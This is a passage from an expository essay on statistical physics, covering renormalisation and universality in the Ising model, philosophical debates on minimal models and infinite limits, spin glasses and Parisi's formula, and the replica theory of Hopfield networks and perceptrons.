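This accounts for universality. Two materials may start with different diagonal couplings and have different transition temperatures, but if each is at its own transition, repeated steps take both to the same fixed point. The critical exponents follow from the rates of growth near that point, which do not depend on the initial couplings. The features that matter are the number of dimensions, the symmetry between up and down, and the short range of the forces. A fluid near its critical point shares these features, with densities above and below the critical value corresponding to up and down.

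Hohm's truncated calculation is much better at explaining why exponents are shared than at computing them. It gives 0.64 for the exponent that governs how far correlations reach, while the exact value on the square grid is 1. Hohm also takes K = 1/3, or kT/J = 3, as the transition, but this is only rough because the ordinary Ising model starts with no diagonal coupling. If the two equations start at L = 0, a K of about 0.39 leads to the fixed point, which puts the transition at kT/J = 2.55. More careful calculations keep more couplings and get closer to the exact values.

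The ideal gas law also holds for many different substances, but Morita argues in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity* that this differs from universality at a critical point. The derivation of the gas law starts from an already simplified model of molecules, whereas the renormalisation group starts from a varied collection of systems and shows which of their differences stop mattering. The virial expansion weakens this contrast a little, because it similarly shows that interactions become negligible in a thin gas. But they become negligible because the molecules are far apart, whereas at a critical point the details stop mattering even though the spins interact strongly.

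### Three dimensions without a closed form

Nobody has found a closed form for the cubic grid, and its numbers come from computation.

| Grid | Transition (kT/J), mean-field theory | Transition (kT/J), actual | Magnetisation exponent, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | none | none |
| Square | 4 | 2.269 (exact) | 1/8 (exact) |
| Cubic | 6 | about 4.51 | about 0.326 |

Mean-field theory gives an exponent of 1/2 in every dimension. This value is correct only in four or more dimensions, where each spin has enough neighbours that their fluctuations matter less.

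Simulation gives the exponent 0.326, and the conformal bootstrap gives it with greater precision. At its transition, a grid looks statistically the same at every magnification. Physicists assume that it also looks statistically the same under all transformations that preserve angles. This symmetry determines how each quantity's correlations fall off with distance, except for one number, called the quantity's scaling dimension. Physicists can calculate the correlation among four points by pairing the points in different ways, and every pairing must give the same result. Most choices of scaling dimensions fail this check. *Solving the 3D Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap* (2012) reported that the Ising model seems to lie at a corner of the region of choices that remain.

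Later work has shrunk the region almost to a point. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) gives scaling dimensions of 0.5181489 for the spin and 1.412625 for the energy, more precise than any simulation. The magnetisation exponent is then 0.5181489 / (3 − 1.412625), or 0.3264. *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions* (Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) gives good reason to trust such results. It compared bootstrap values of other Ising exponents with simulations and with several forms of the renormalisation group, and found very good agreement. The comparison included fractional dimensions between three and four, where the equations still make sense.

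Still, the bootstrap starts from the symmetry, not from the spins and their couplings. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* points out that even exact exponents from this method would leave open whether the grid has the symmetry at its transition. The calculation also gives no simple reason why the exponent is 0.326 rather than, say, 0.35. The 2012 work offered only the hope that the corner would lead to some analytical understanding. Physicists can therefore explain why water and a uniaxial magnet have the same exponent much better than they can explain its value.

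### Does a caricature explain anything?

The Ising model leaves out nearly everything about a real magnet, and even more about water. Philosophers disagree about how such a model can explain the behaviour of real systems. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that it explains because there is an account of why the details that distinguish a whole class of systems are irrelevant, not because it has features in common with the real system. Their main example is a model of a fluid in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. No real fluid looks like this, yet the model reproduces the profile of a smooth flow through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. They say a renormalisation argument explains this by showing that the model and real fluids belong to the same class.

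Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raised three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. First, belonging to the same class is a symmetrical relation, so if the model explains the fluid, the fluid should also explain the model, and scientists never argue that way. Second, membership in the class looks like a common feature, which Batterman and Rice wanted to do without. Third, they require an explanation to show why very different systems share the features that matter. Lange sees no reason for this, since one can explain a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry without explaining the symmetry.

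McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what the explanation is about. Batterman and Rice want to explain why so many different systems behave alike, not why one fluid behaves as it does. This answers the objection about symmetry, but if the renormalisation argument explains the shared behaviour, the caricature itself explains rather little. McKenna accepts that the caricature does not explain any particular system.

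Both sides have a point about common features. The Ising model and a uniaxial magnet share their dimension, their symmetry and the short range of their forces. These features matter, but listing them would not show that everything else can vary, as the renormalisation group does. Lange's last objection seems right. Physicists understand the gas law although they have not fully justified the Boltzmann distribution, so an explanation can rest on something not yet explained. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, adds that Batterman and Rice cannot answer all their questions with the renormalisation group alone. The calculation takes a system's dimension and symmetry as inputs, so someone has to establish separately that water and a magnet share them. Rodriguez (2021) instead attributes what is special about these explanations to a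 combination of physical and formal analogies between the systems.

Which details matter also depends on the question. The shape of the grid doesn't affect the magnetisation exponent, but it moves the transition from kT/J = 2.27 on the square grid to 3.64 on the triangular one. An engineer who needs to know the temperature at which a particular magnet will lose its magnetisation needs the details that the renormalisation group discards.

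### Is the infinite limit indispensable?

For any finite number of spins, Z is a finite sum of smooth terms, so every quantity derived from it changes smoothly with temperature. A perfectly sharp transition exists only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of spins goes to infinity, but real magnets are finite. Batterman (2017), in *Philosophical Implications of Kadanoff's Work on the Renormalization Group*, considers this a serious problem for the interpretation of physical theories. Jeremy Butterfield disagrees and, in a passage that Batterman quotes, justifies the limit as "mathematically convenient and empirically correct", up to the accuracy required. A bucket of water holds about 10²⁵ molecules, and it freezes so abruptly that no experiment could distinguish the change from a jump.

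John Norton goes further, distinguishing between taking the limit of the properties of larger and larger finite systems, which is an approximation, and describing a system that is actually infinite, which is an idealisation. He argues that the renormalisation group needs only the approximation. Each step assumes that the old and new descriptions have the same Z, which would be useless for infinitely many spins because Z is then generally zero or infinite. He also argues that a true discontinuity in a finite sample would refute the atomic theory of matter. In *Infinite Idealizations*, he traces part of the dispute to a confusion between two changes of level. One is going from a few molecules to very many, which can bring new behaviour, and the other is replacing the molecular description with a thermodynamic one.

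Batterman replies that anyone who thinks the limit is merely convenient should be able to give a less convenient way to find a fixed point without infinitely many steps. This is easy in Hohm's truncated version, which only requires solving two equations. The full calculation is harder because it produces couplings over ever longer distances, and a finite grid can't contain them all. Batterman therefore seems right that the exact fixed point belongs to an infinite system.

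But we can explain universality in a real magnet without the magnet reaching that point. A cube of 10²² atoms is about twenty million atoms wide, so the block size can double 24 times before the blocks fill the cube. That is enough for most irrelevant differences to become very small, and the exponents experimenters measure come from the behaviour near the fixed point. In *Explaining universality*, Wu (2021) likewise concludes that the key to the explanation need not involve infinite systems, although physicists refer to them along the way.

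### What closed forms contribute

On the five tests, mean-field theory is compact and easy to grasp, and anyone can use it to work out what happens with more neighbours or a stronger coupling. But its derivation relies on an approximation that fails badly in low dimensions. This failure isn't apparent from the equation, but the theory can be used to check for it through Vitaly Ginzburg's criterion, which compares the fluctuations near the transition with the magnetisation. Mean-field theory is unreliable where the fluctuations are not much smaller than the magnetisation.

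Onsager's solution does best on derivation, since it follows from the energies of the spins with no approximation beyond the thermodynamic limit. It is also compact and covers every temperature. It is of limited use for new questions, because it does not apply once an external field or a third dimension is added. It is also only partly graspable, since the double integral shows where the transition lies, but hardly anyone could see from it that the magnetisation exponent is 1/8.

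The renormalisation group usually gives no single formula, and its numbers depend on what the physicist discards. But physicists can use it to work out whether changing some detail of the material would change the exponents, which they can't learn from the exact solution. They can also use it to identify where its conclusions no longer apply. Sufficiently long-range forces, a different symmetry or random couplings, as in spin glasses, can lead to another fixed point or to none that anyone knows how to find.

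The closed form was most valuable as a check. Before 1944 a physicist could believe that the errors of mean-field theory affected only the transition temperature. The exact value of 1/8 showed that the exponent was wrong too, and any later theory had to reproduce it. An exact formula also settles whether a transition exists when approximations disagree, as they do for the chain. But Peierls explained why the square grid magnetises without using a closed form, and physicists came to understand why fluids and magnets share exponents although the cubic grid still has no closed form. The lack of a closed form for a trained neural network therefore does not prove that people cannot understand it. Some theorists look for universality in very wide networks. They would have to show, as Wilson did for magnets, which details of a network can change without affecting the behaviour they want to explain.

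## Spin glasses: knowing the typical sample without knowing the one at hand

The ideal gas and the Ising magnet consist of identical parts that all follow the same rule. In a spin glass, a disordered magnetic material, the forces differ from pair to pair. One example is gold with a few per cent of iron. The iron atoms sit at random places, and the distance between two of them determines whether their magnetic moments tend to point in the same direction or in opposite directions.

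Three spins are enough to show the difficulty. In an example from Parisi's *Nobel Lecture* (2023), spins A and B have lower energy when they point the same way, as do B and C, but A and C have lower energy when they point in opposite directions. No arrangement satisfies all three pairs, and physicists call such a triangle frustrated. If every coupling has strength J, six of the eight microstates violate one pair and have energy −J, while the other two violate all three and have energy +3J. Without frustration, only two microstates would share the lowest energy. A large spin glass contains many frustrated loops that share spins, so it has a vast number of different arrangements with nearly the same low energy.

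### Why log Z is the quantity to average

The iron atoms stay where they were when the alloy solidified, while the spins keep flipping. Physicists call this kind of randomness, fixed once for each sample, quenched disorder. Two samples from the same melt have different couplings and therefore different partition functions Z, so a theory of both has to average over the couplings. Charbonneau (2022), in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*, credits Robert Brout with an early explanation, from the late 1950s, of why one must average log Z and not Z. A sample's free energy is −kT log Z, where Z is computed from that sample's own couplings. Averaging Z first would describe impurities that move and reach equilibrium with the spins.

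The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose log Z is 100 in 99 of 100 samples and 200 in the other one. The average of log Z is 101, close to the value in almost every sample. The logarithm of the average Z is about 195, because the one sample with the larger value contributes nearly all of the average Z.

In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model in which every spin interacts with every other. Its energy is

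E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of the N spins, and each Jᵢⱼ is an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/N. Sherrington expected mean-field theory to be exact here, as it is in the Curie–Weiss model. If one measures temperature in units that make k equal to 1, the transition lies at T = 1.

The average of Z is easy to calculate for this model and equals 2ᴺ exp(N/4T²). Above the transition, the logarithm of this average, divided by N, equals the average of (log Z)/N. Far enough below the transition, the two cannot be equal, because that would imply an entropy of log 2 − 1/(4T²) per spin, which is negative for temperatures under 0.6. Entropy is essentially the logarithm of the number of microstates the system moves among, and that number cannot be less than one.

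The average of log Z is worth the effort of calculating because log Z per spin is self-averaging, meaning it takes nearly the same value in almost every large sample. So does the lowest energy per spin, because each coupling has only a small influence on it and the deviations largely cancel. In a sample of a million spins, its standard deviation from sample to sample is at most 0.0007, around an average of about −0.763. But the arrangement of spins that reaches the lowest energy differs from sample to sample. Self-averaging plays the same role in a spin glass as the likeness of the molecules does in a gas, because the couplings, though all different, come from the same distribution.

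### The replica method and an impossible entropy

To average log Z, physicists start from the identity

log Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies of the sample, called replicas, which have the same couplings and do not interact. Averaging over the couplings links the replicas, because an arrangement of spins that has low energy in one also has low energy in the others. For two replicas, the average contains the factor exp(Nq²/2T²), where q is their overlap. To compute the overlap, multiply the two replicas' spins at each site and average the products over all sites. It is 1 if all the spins match and 0 if half of them do.

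With n replicas, there are n(n − 1)/2 overlaps. For large N, one table of overlaps dominates the average, and the theorist looks for that table instead of summing over microstates. The theorist then treats n as a continuous number and lets it shrink to zero, although nobody knows what a table of overlaps among zero replicas would be. Parisi once asked the mathematician Raoul Bott whether one could define a matrix with zero elements, and Bott gave up after trying for a few minutes.

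Sherrington and Kirkpatrick made the natural assumption that all overlaps are equal. Their common value then satisfies

q = average of tanh²(y√q / T),

where y is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This resembles the mean-field equation of the Ising model, with a random field in place of the neighbours' average. Below T = 1 it has a solution with q greater than zero. But Sherrington and Kirkpatrick noticed that the entropy at zero temperature came out at −0.16 per spin, so that a hundred spins would have about a ten-millionth of a microstate between them. The energy was wrong as well, at −0.798 per spin against about −0.76 in simulations.

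David Thouless, who refereed their article, had the calculation checked and found no error. In 1978 he and Jairo de Almeida showed that the choice of equal overlaps was unstable at low temperatures. Different pairs of replicas must therefore have different overlaps, but there are infinitely many ways to choose them. Parisi divided the n replicas into groups of m, with one overlap inside a group and another between groups. Others had tried this with whole-number values of m, but Parisi let m lie between 0 and 1. With m = 1/2, for example, n replicas formed 2n groups of half a replica each. The energy now agreed with the simulations, and the entropy rose to −0.01. He then divided the groups into smaller groups, and repeated the division infinitely many times. By the end of 1979 he had an entropy of zero and an energy of about −0.7633.

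The fractional replicas do not appear in the final formula. In modern notation, its unknown is a function α(s) that never decreases and reaches 1 by s = 1. For large N,

(log Z)/N → minimum over α of [log 2 + u(0,0) − (1/2T²) ∫ s α(s) ds],

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and u(s,x) solves

∂u/∂s = −(1/2T²)[∂²u/∂x² + α(s)(∂u/∂x)²], with u(1,x) = log cosh x.

Above the transition temperature, the best choice is α = 1 throughout, and the formula reduces to log 2 + 1/(4T²), the same value that the average of Z gives. Below that temperature, the order parameter is a function instead of a single number.

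### When physicists understood the formula

In 1979 nobody could say what this function described. Parisi recalls that he had "no sound idea" of its meaning and turned to other problems. According to Charbonneau, the referee of Parisi's first article on the method found the construction incomprehensible but recommended publication because the numbers were reasonable. In 1980 Thouless, de Almeida and Michael Kosterlitz confirmed that the new solution was stable near the transition, but still asked what the formal manipulations meant physically.

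Parisi found the meaning of α(s) a few years later. Below the transition, a sample can settle into any of many equilibrium states, each with its own pattern of average spin directions. α(s) is the probability, averaged over samples, that two copies of a sample at equilibrium have an overlap of at most s (ignoring the overlap's sign, which changes when all the spins of one copy flip). The states form a kind of family tree, and two states are more alike the more recently their branches divided.

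The interpretation also showed that not every quantity is self-averaging. The distribution of overlaps within one sample varies from sample to sample, however large the samples are, so even a complete theory of the family can only give probabilities for overlaps. Parisi writes that when he first saw these results he thought his theory must be wrong. *An informal introduction to the Parisi formula* (2024) calls the persistence of this randomness the surprising part of the theory, because so many other quantities become practically certain in large systems.

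Parisi's theory let physicists explain why a spin glass becomes less magnetised when it is cooled before a weak magnetic field is applied than when it is cooled in the field. According to the theory, the first sample stays in the state it had already reached, whereas the second can settle into the state best suited to the field. The theory gives a separate formula for each case, and measurements on real materials agree qualitatively with both.

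Proving the formula took much longer. Francesco Guerra's *Broken Replica Symmetry Bounds in the Mean Field Spin Glass Model* (2002) proved that the true free energy cannot be lower than Parisi's value. Michel Talagrand then proved that it cannot be higher. His proof did not establish the tree of states, which Dmitry Panchenko later derived by a different method. Nobody has yet turned the original calculation with replicas into a proof. *Introduction to the SK model* (2014) still calls it "a big mystery" and describes how physicists discovered the structure of the states by reverse engineering the formula.

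In 1979 physicists could make predictions with the formula, but they do not seem to have understood spin glasses through it yet. They had a stable solution with the right energy, but they could not say what would happen in a new experiment that depended on the order parameter. They could do so once they knew what the overlaps meant, about twenty years before the proof, though they still lacked certainty. Parisi concedes that around 1990 the true structure could still have been more complicated than the one he proposed, even though simulations agreed with his solution. Beisbart requires good reason to accept an explanation, and by that standard the simulations were already a good reason and the proof was a much better one.

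### Samples that are hard to solve

Parisi's formula gives the lowest energy per spin but not an arrangement of the spins with that energy. In 1982 Francisco Barahona showed that finding such an arrangement, called a ground state, is NP-hard for spin glasses on a three-dimensional grid. A fast method that worked for every set of couplings would also yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The problem is hard because spins can imitate logic circuits. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) shows how to choose couplings so that the ground states of a grid encode any given logical function. A general method for finding ground states would therefore also find inputs that make a complicated circuit output "true".

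Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, show that some properties of infinite spin systems are impossible to calculate, not just slow to calculate. They design an infinite grid in which, in the ground state, each layer of spins represents the next step of a computer program, and an external field on the first layer supplies the input. They add blocks of spins that all point one way or all the other, depending on a single bit of the program, so the magnetisation of the whole grid depends on what the program does in the long run. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. It follows that no general procedure can calculate the magnetisation of these grids, the range of their correlations or their partition function at zero temperature from their couplings. *Constructing and proving the ground state of a generalized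 Ising model* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion from another unsolvable problem, whether a given set of tiles can cover the plane.

Gu and colleagues' theorem concerns infinite grids made of copies of one carefully designed block, not random spin glasses. One can always find the ground state of a finite grid by checking every microstate, however long that takes, but Gu and colleagues reply that physicists need infinite systems to understand real ones. Norton's view that the infinite limit is only an approximation to large finite systems helps less with the designed grids than with an ordinary magnet. If we had a general rule for how large a finite grid must be before its magnetisation comes close to the infinite value, we could calculate the infinite value, which Gu and colleagues proved impossible. Still, they give no reason to think that gold containing iron, or the plain cubic Ising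 model, behaves like a designed grid.

### Why the typical sample is easier

Barahona's result leaves open how hard most samples are, because a few specially chosen sets of couplings are enough to make a problem NP-hard. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem is also NP-hard if the couplings can take any values, and even a rough approximation is then hard to find. For random couplings, however, Montanari (2018), in *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, gave an algorithm that finds an arrangement within any chosen fraction ε of the lowest energy, with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. It needs C(ε)N² operations, where C(ε) depends only on ε. Since the sample has about N²/2 couplings, the running time for any fixed ε grows no faster than the time needed to read them.

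The algorithm starts with every spin undecided and moves each one towards up or down in many small steps. At each step it multiplies the table of couplings by the current values and adjusts the result with functions taken from Parisi's equation. At the end it rounds every value to +1 or −1. The theory of the whole family therefore helps to solve a single sample whose couplings are known. A simpler method, which takes the signs of the leading eigenvector of the coupling table, reaches an energy of only about −0.637 per spin, or 83% of the optimum.

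Montanari had to assume that α(s) strictly increases up to the largest overlap at every sufficiently low temperature. Physicists call this full replica symmetry breaking. If α were flat over some range, pairs of good arrangements would rarely have overlaps in that range. Good arrangements would then tend to lie in separate clusters, and an algorithm that moves in small steps could get stuck. Theorists regard such a gap in the overlaps as a sign that even typical samples are hard.

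Physicists had long believed the assumption, and there is now a proposed proof. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, derives it for every temperature below the transition. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, extends the result to zero temperature, using arguments that he says ChatGPT 5.6 generated and he verified. Both papers are preprints and cover only the case without an external field. *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (2026) takes up the case with one. Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*, still treat the zero-temperature property as a hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, they reduce the work to order N²/ε for large enough samples, not counting solving Parisi's equation.

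An arrangement with nearly the lowest energy can be very different from the best one. Chen points out that full replica symmetry breaking at zero temperature implies pairs of near-optimal arrangements with every overlap from 0 to 1, where an overlap of 0 means that the two agree on only about half of their spins. Parisi's formula gives (log Z)/N for almost every large sample, but computing Z exactly is hard on average, according to a proof by David Gamarnik that Montanari cites.

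### The family and the named sample

A compact theory of a random family can be complete for averages and still contain no information about the microstate of a particular member. A symmetry shows this for Parisi's formula. If we flip some of the spins and reverse the sign of every coupling between a flipped spin and an unflipped one, the energy does not change, and the new couplings are exactly as probable as the old ones. So before we look at the couplings, every arrangement of the spins has the same chance of having the lowest energy. Someone who knows only the formula can predict the lowest energy of a million-spin sample to about one part in a thousand, but can only guess whether two given spins agree in its ground state.

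As a description of the family, the formula does well on the five tests. It is short, and Talagrand proved that it follows from the distribution of the couplings. It applies at any temperature, and the same constant, 0.763, determines how well one can divide a large random network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Parisi's tree lets one grasp the qualitative consequences, though hardly anyone could get the number 0.763 just by looking at the equation. Most of the formula's limits are clear from the conditions of the proof, which assumes many spins, independent random couplings, and an interaction between every pair. Real alloys violate the last condition. Simulations in three dimensions agree with many of the theory's qualitative predictions, but nobody has solved the three-dimensional model.

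A description of one particular sample cannot pass even the first test. A thousand spins have 499,500 independent random couplings, and the list of them can't be made much shorter. Montanari's algorithm can use the couplings to find a good arrangement of the spins, but its output gives no simple reason why a particular spin points up.

The weights of a trained neural network are also fixed while the network runs, so theorists can treat them as quenched disorder. Theorists have solved some memory networks with the replica method, and Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala (2026), in *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist*, teach it as a tool for machine learning in general. Such results describe the typical network of a family. To learn how a particular network behaves, someone has to calculate with its own weights. But training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another,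 so a trained network, unlike a sample with independent random couplings, may have a much shorter description than its list of weights.

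## The Hopfield network and the perceptron: neural networks solved like magnets

The low-energy states of a spin glass follow from its random couplings and don't represent anything. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield instead began with the states he wanted and chose couplings that would give them low energy, so that the system could serve as a memory. Given part of an item, such a memory supplies the rest. In Hopfield's example, entering "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the full reference to Kramers and Wannier's 1941 article.

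### A memory made of spins

A Hopfield network has N neurons, each in the state +1 (firing) or −1 (silent). Neuron i receives the input

hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ

from the others. The neurons update one at a time, in random order, and each takes the sign of its input. If the coupling between two neurons is the same in both directions, the network has an energy. As Hohm notes, it is the spin-glass energy E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ, with neurons in place of spins. A neuron that changes to match its input lowers E by 2|hᵢ|. The energy therefore never rises, and the network comes to rest in a local minimum, a state that no change of a single neuron can improve.

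To store p patterns, each a list of N signs ξᵢ, Hopfield set

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ,

where the sum runs over the patterns. Two neurons that agree in most patterns get a positive coupling, and two that mostly disagree get a negative one. The rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in the 1940s that connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, finds it surprising that the rule works, because it uses only the states of two neurons, while an energy minimum is a property of the whole network.

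With one stored pattern, it is easy to see why a Hopfield network works. If we call a neuron "up" whenever it agrees with the pattern, all the couplings become equal and positive. The network is then the Curie–Weiss magnet, in which every spin acts on every other, and recalling the pattern is the same as magnetising.

When the network stores more than one pattern, the patterns interfere with each other. If the network is exactly in one stored pattern, each neuron's input multiplied by its correct state equals 1, from the pattern itself, plus a random contribution from the other patterns, called crosstalk. For p patterns in N neurons, the crosstalk has a variance of about p/N. A neuron flips to the wrong state if its crosstalk is below −1. With 100 random patterns in 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the crosstalk is 0.32, and about one neuron in 1,300 flips at the first update.

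Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 neurons. When he stored five patterns in 100 neurons, they were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to states quite different from the stored patterns. He concluded that a network of N neurons can store about 0.15N patterns before errors become severe.

### Three order parameters

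Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, replaced this estimate with a theory. They let the number of patterns grow with the network, so that p = αN, and used the replica method to average log Z over random patterns. Three numbers then describe the state of the network:

- m is its overlap with the pattern it is recalling. It is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for a state unrelated to the pattern, and the share of wrong neurons is (1 − m)/2.
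- q measures how firmly the neurons are frozen. It is the average, over all neurons, of the square of each neuron's mean state.
- r measures the crosstalk. It is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the other patterns, divided by α.

For a single recalled pattern, and in units that make k equal to 1, the three satisfy

m = average of tanh[(m + z√(αr))/T]

q = average of tanh²[(m + z√(αr))/T]

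r = q / [1 − (1 − q)/T]²,

where z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The temperature T stands for randomness in the updates. Each neuron feels a pull of strength m towards the recalled pattern and a random push of typical size √(αr) from the others. If α is zero, the push disappears and the first equation becomes the mean-field equation of a magnet, m = tanh(m/T). If m is zero, only the push remains and the network is a spin glass.

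The solutions divide the possible loads and temperatures into four regions.

| Region | m | q | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| T above 1 + √α | 0 | 0 | The neurons flip at random |
| Spin glass | 0 | above 0 | It freezes in states unrelated to any single pattern |
| Metastable recall: α below 0.138, low T | above 0 | above 0 | It can recall patterns, but glassy states have lower free energy |
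| Stable recall: α below 0.051, still lower T | above 0 | above 0 | It can recall patterns, and these states have the lowest free energy |

Between 0.051 and 0.138 stored patterns per neuron, the network still works as a memory, even though its recall states are not the most probable states in equilibrium. Amit and colleagues found that the energy barriers around these states grow in proportion to N, the number of neurons, so a large network that starts near a pattern stays near it. A calculation that considered only the states with the lowest free energy would miss most of the range in which the network is useful.

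The theory also shows that some mixtures of three patterns become stable false memories at low temperature when α is below about 0.03. When the number of patterns is small and fixed, mixtures appear only below T = 0.46, while the patterns themselves are stable up to T = 1. Random updates at a temperature between these two values therefore remove the false memories and keep the true ones, which is hard to guess from the storage rule.

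### Why recall fails all at once

At zero temperature the three equations reduce to one. Write x for m/√(2αr), which compares the pull of the pattern with the crosstalk. Then m = erf(x), the probability that a number from a bell curve lies within x√2 standard deviations of its mean, and

√(2α) = erf(x)/x − (2/√π) exp(−x²).

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, rises to about 0.525 at x = 1.51, and falls again. For small α, two values of x solve the equation, and the larger one describes stable recall. As α grows, the two solutions approach each other and meet when √(2α) reaches 0.525, which gives α = 0.138. Beyond that point, there is no solution with m above zero. The overlap m is still 0.967 when the solutions meet, so it jumps from 0.967 to zero.

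The cause is feedback. Each wrong neuron weakens the pull of the pattern and can strengthen the crosstalk, which makes more neurons go wrong. Just below the limit, crosstalk flips about 0.4% of the neurons at the first update, and the errors spread until they reach about 1.5%. Just above it, they spread until the pattern is lost.

For a network of 1,000 neurons, the theory predicts practically no errors with 50 patterns and about one wrong neuron per pattern with 100. With 138 there are about 15 wrong neurons per pattern, and with 150 the network recalls none of them. (In so small a network the change is less sharp than in the limit of large N.)

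Other researchers had shown that the patterns are exactly stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 log N) of them. This limit is 72 for 1,000 neurons, and it becomes a smaller share of N as the network grows. Amit and colleagues resolved the apparent conflict by distinguishing the share of neurons that are wrong from the number that are wrong. At a fixed small α, the share is tiny, but in a large enough network even a tiny share means that some neurons are wrong.

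### How the simulations compared

Simulations confirm the jump. Stiefvater, Müller and Kühn (1996), in *Averaging and finite-size analysis for disorder*, started networks of up to 5,120 neurons in a stored pattern and let them settle. The final overlaps with that pattern clustered around 0.95 and 0.3, with a clear gap between them. In larger networks, nearly all runs ended in the upper cluster when the number of stored patterns was below capacity, and in the lower cluster when it was above.

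The theory predicts an overlap of zero. An overlap of 0.3 is higher, but it still means that 35% of the neurons are wrong. Amit and colleagues had reported such remnants in their longer account, *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), and judged them too inaccurate to count as recall. They had already pointed out that some states can be stable against any single flip but not against noise, and a simulation at zero temperature can stop in such a state.

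The exact capacity was harder to agree on. The theory gave 0.1379, while early simulations gave 0.144 ± 0.009. The theory assumed that all replicas have equal overlaps, which is wrong at low temperature, and the theorists suspected that this caused the difference. A calculation with one step of Parisi's scheme then gave 0.144, which seemed to confirm the simulations. But Steffan and Kühn (1994), in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, repeated the calculation and got 0.138186, or 0.138187 with a second step.

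Stiefvater and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the simulations. Above the capacity, the share of patterns that a network recalls shrinks exponentially with N, so one should average its logarithm, as with Z in a spin glass. In their own data, this correction mattered less than the choice of curve used to extrapolate to large networks. A straight line gave a capacity of 0.139 and a better-fitting quadratic gave 0.141, with an uncertainty of 0.0015. They thought the remaining 2% gap between simulation and theory was probably real, perhaps because the simulated networks get stuck behind small barriers that the equilibrium theory ignores.

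The theory is also not fully proved. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) still describes the replica calculation behind the phase diagram as non-rigorous.

### Counting the weights that fit

In a Hopfield network, a formula fixes the weights, and only the neurons change. Learning from examples requires changing the weights. The simplest network that learns this way is the perceptron, a device from the 1950s that sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of the N numbers in an input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum.

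In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner treated the weights as the microstates. Given p random patterns with random labels, she asked what fraction V of all weight settings gives every pattern its correct label. Here log V takes the place of log Z, and the order parameter is the overlap between two typical settings that fit. Each new pattern rules out some settings and makes the remaining ones more alike. At the capacity, the overlap reaches 1 and nothing is left. If the sum must also clear zero by a margin κ (with the weights scaled so that it has variance 1), the capacity in patterns per weight is

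α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (z + κ)² φ(z) dz,

where φ is the bell curve and the integral runs from −κ to infinity. For κ = 0 the integral is 1/2, so the capacity is two random patterns per weight. For κ = 1 it is only 0.52.

Thomas Cover had found the capacity of two patterns per weight in 1965 with an exact count. For p patterns in general position, the fraction of labellings that a perceptron with N weights can produce equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This fraction is exactly one half when p = 2N. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can produce about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 patterns but only about 1.5% of those of 2,100. Cover's count needs random labels but not random patterns, so the result depends less on artificial data than it seems to.

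Gardner's result also shows that the Hebbian rule uses only a small part of a Hopfield network's capacity. Each neuron in the network is a perceptron that has to produce its own state from the states of the others. With the best possible weights, the network could therefore hold about 2N random patterns as stable states, roughly fourteen times as many as with the Hebbian rule. Without a margin, though, these patterns would have little resistance to errors in the input.

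### Learning from a teacher

A perceptron that fits random labels has learned nothing it can use on new inputs. To study generalisation, theorists let a "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights label random inputs, and give these examples to a "student". If R is the overlap between their weights, the student gets a fraction arccos(R)/π of new inputs wrong. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby treated such training as a random process that leads to a Boltzmann distribution over networks, with a temperature.

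With continuous weights, the student's error falls gradually as examples accumulate. If every weight is +1 or −1, the error of a student that fits all the examples also falls gradually at first, but it drops suddenly to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight. A student with 1,000 binary weights therefore needs about 1,245 examples to determine all of them. No method could determine them with fewer than 1,000, since each label carries at most one bit.

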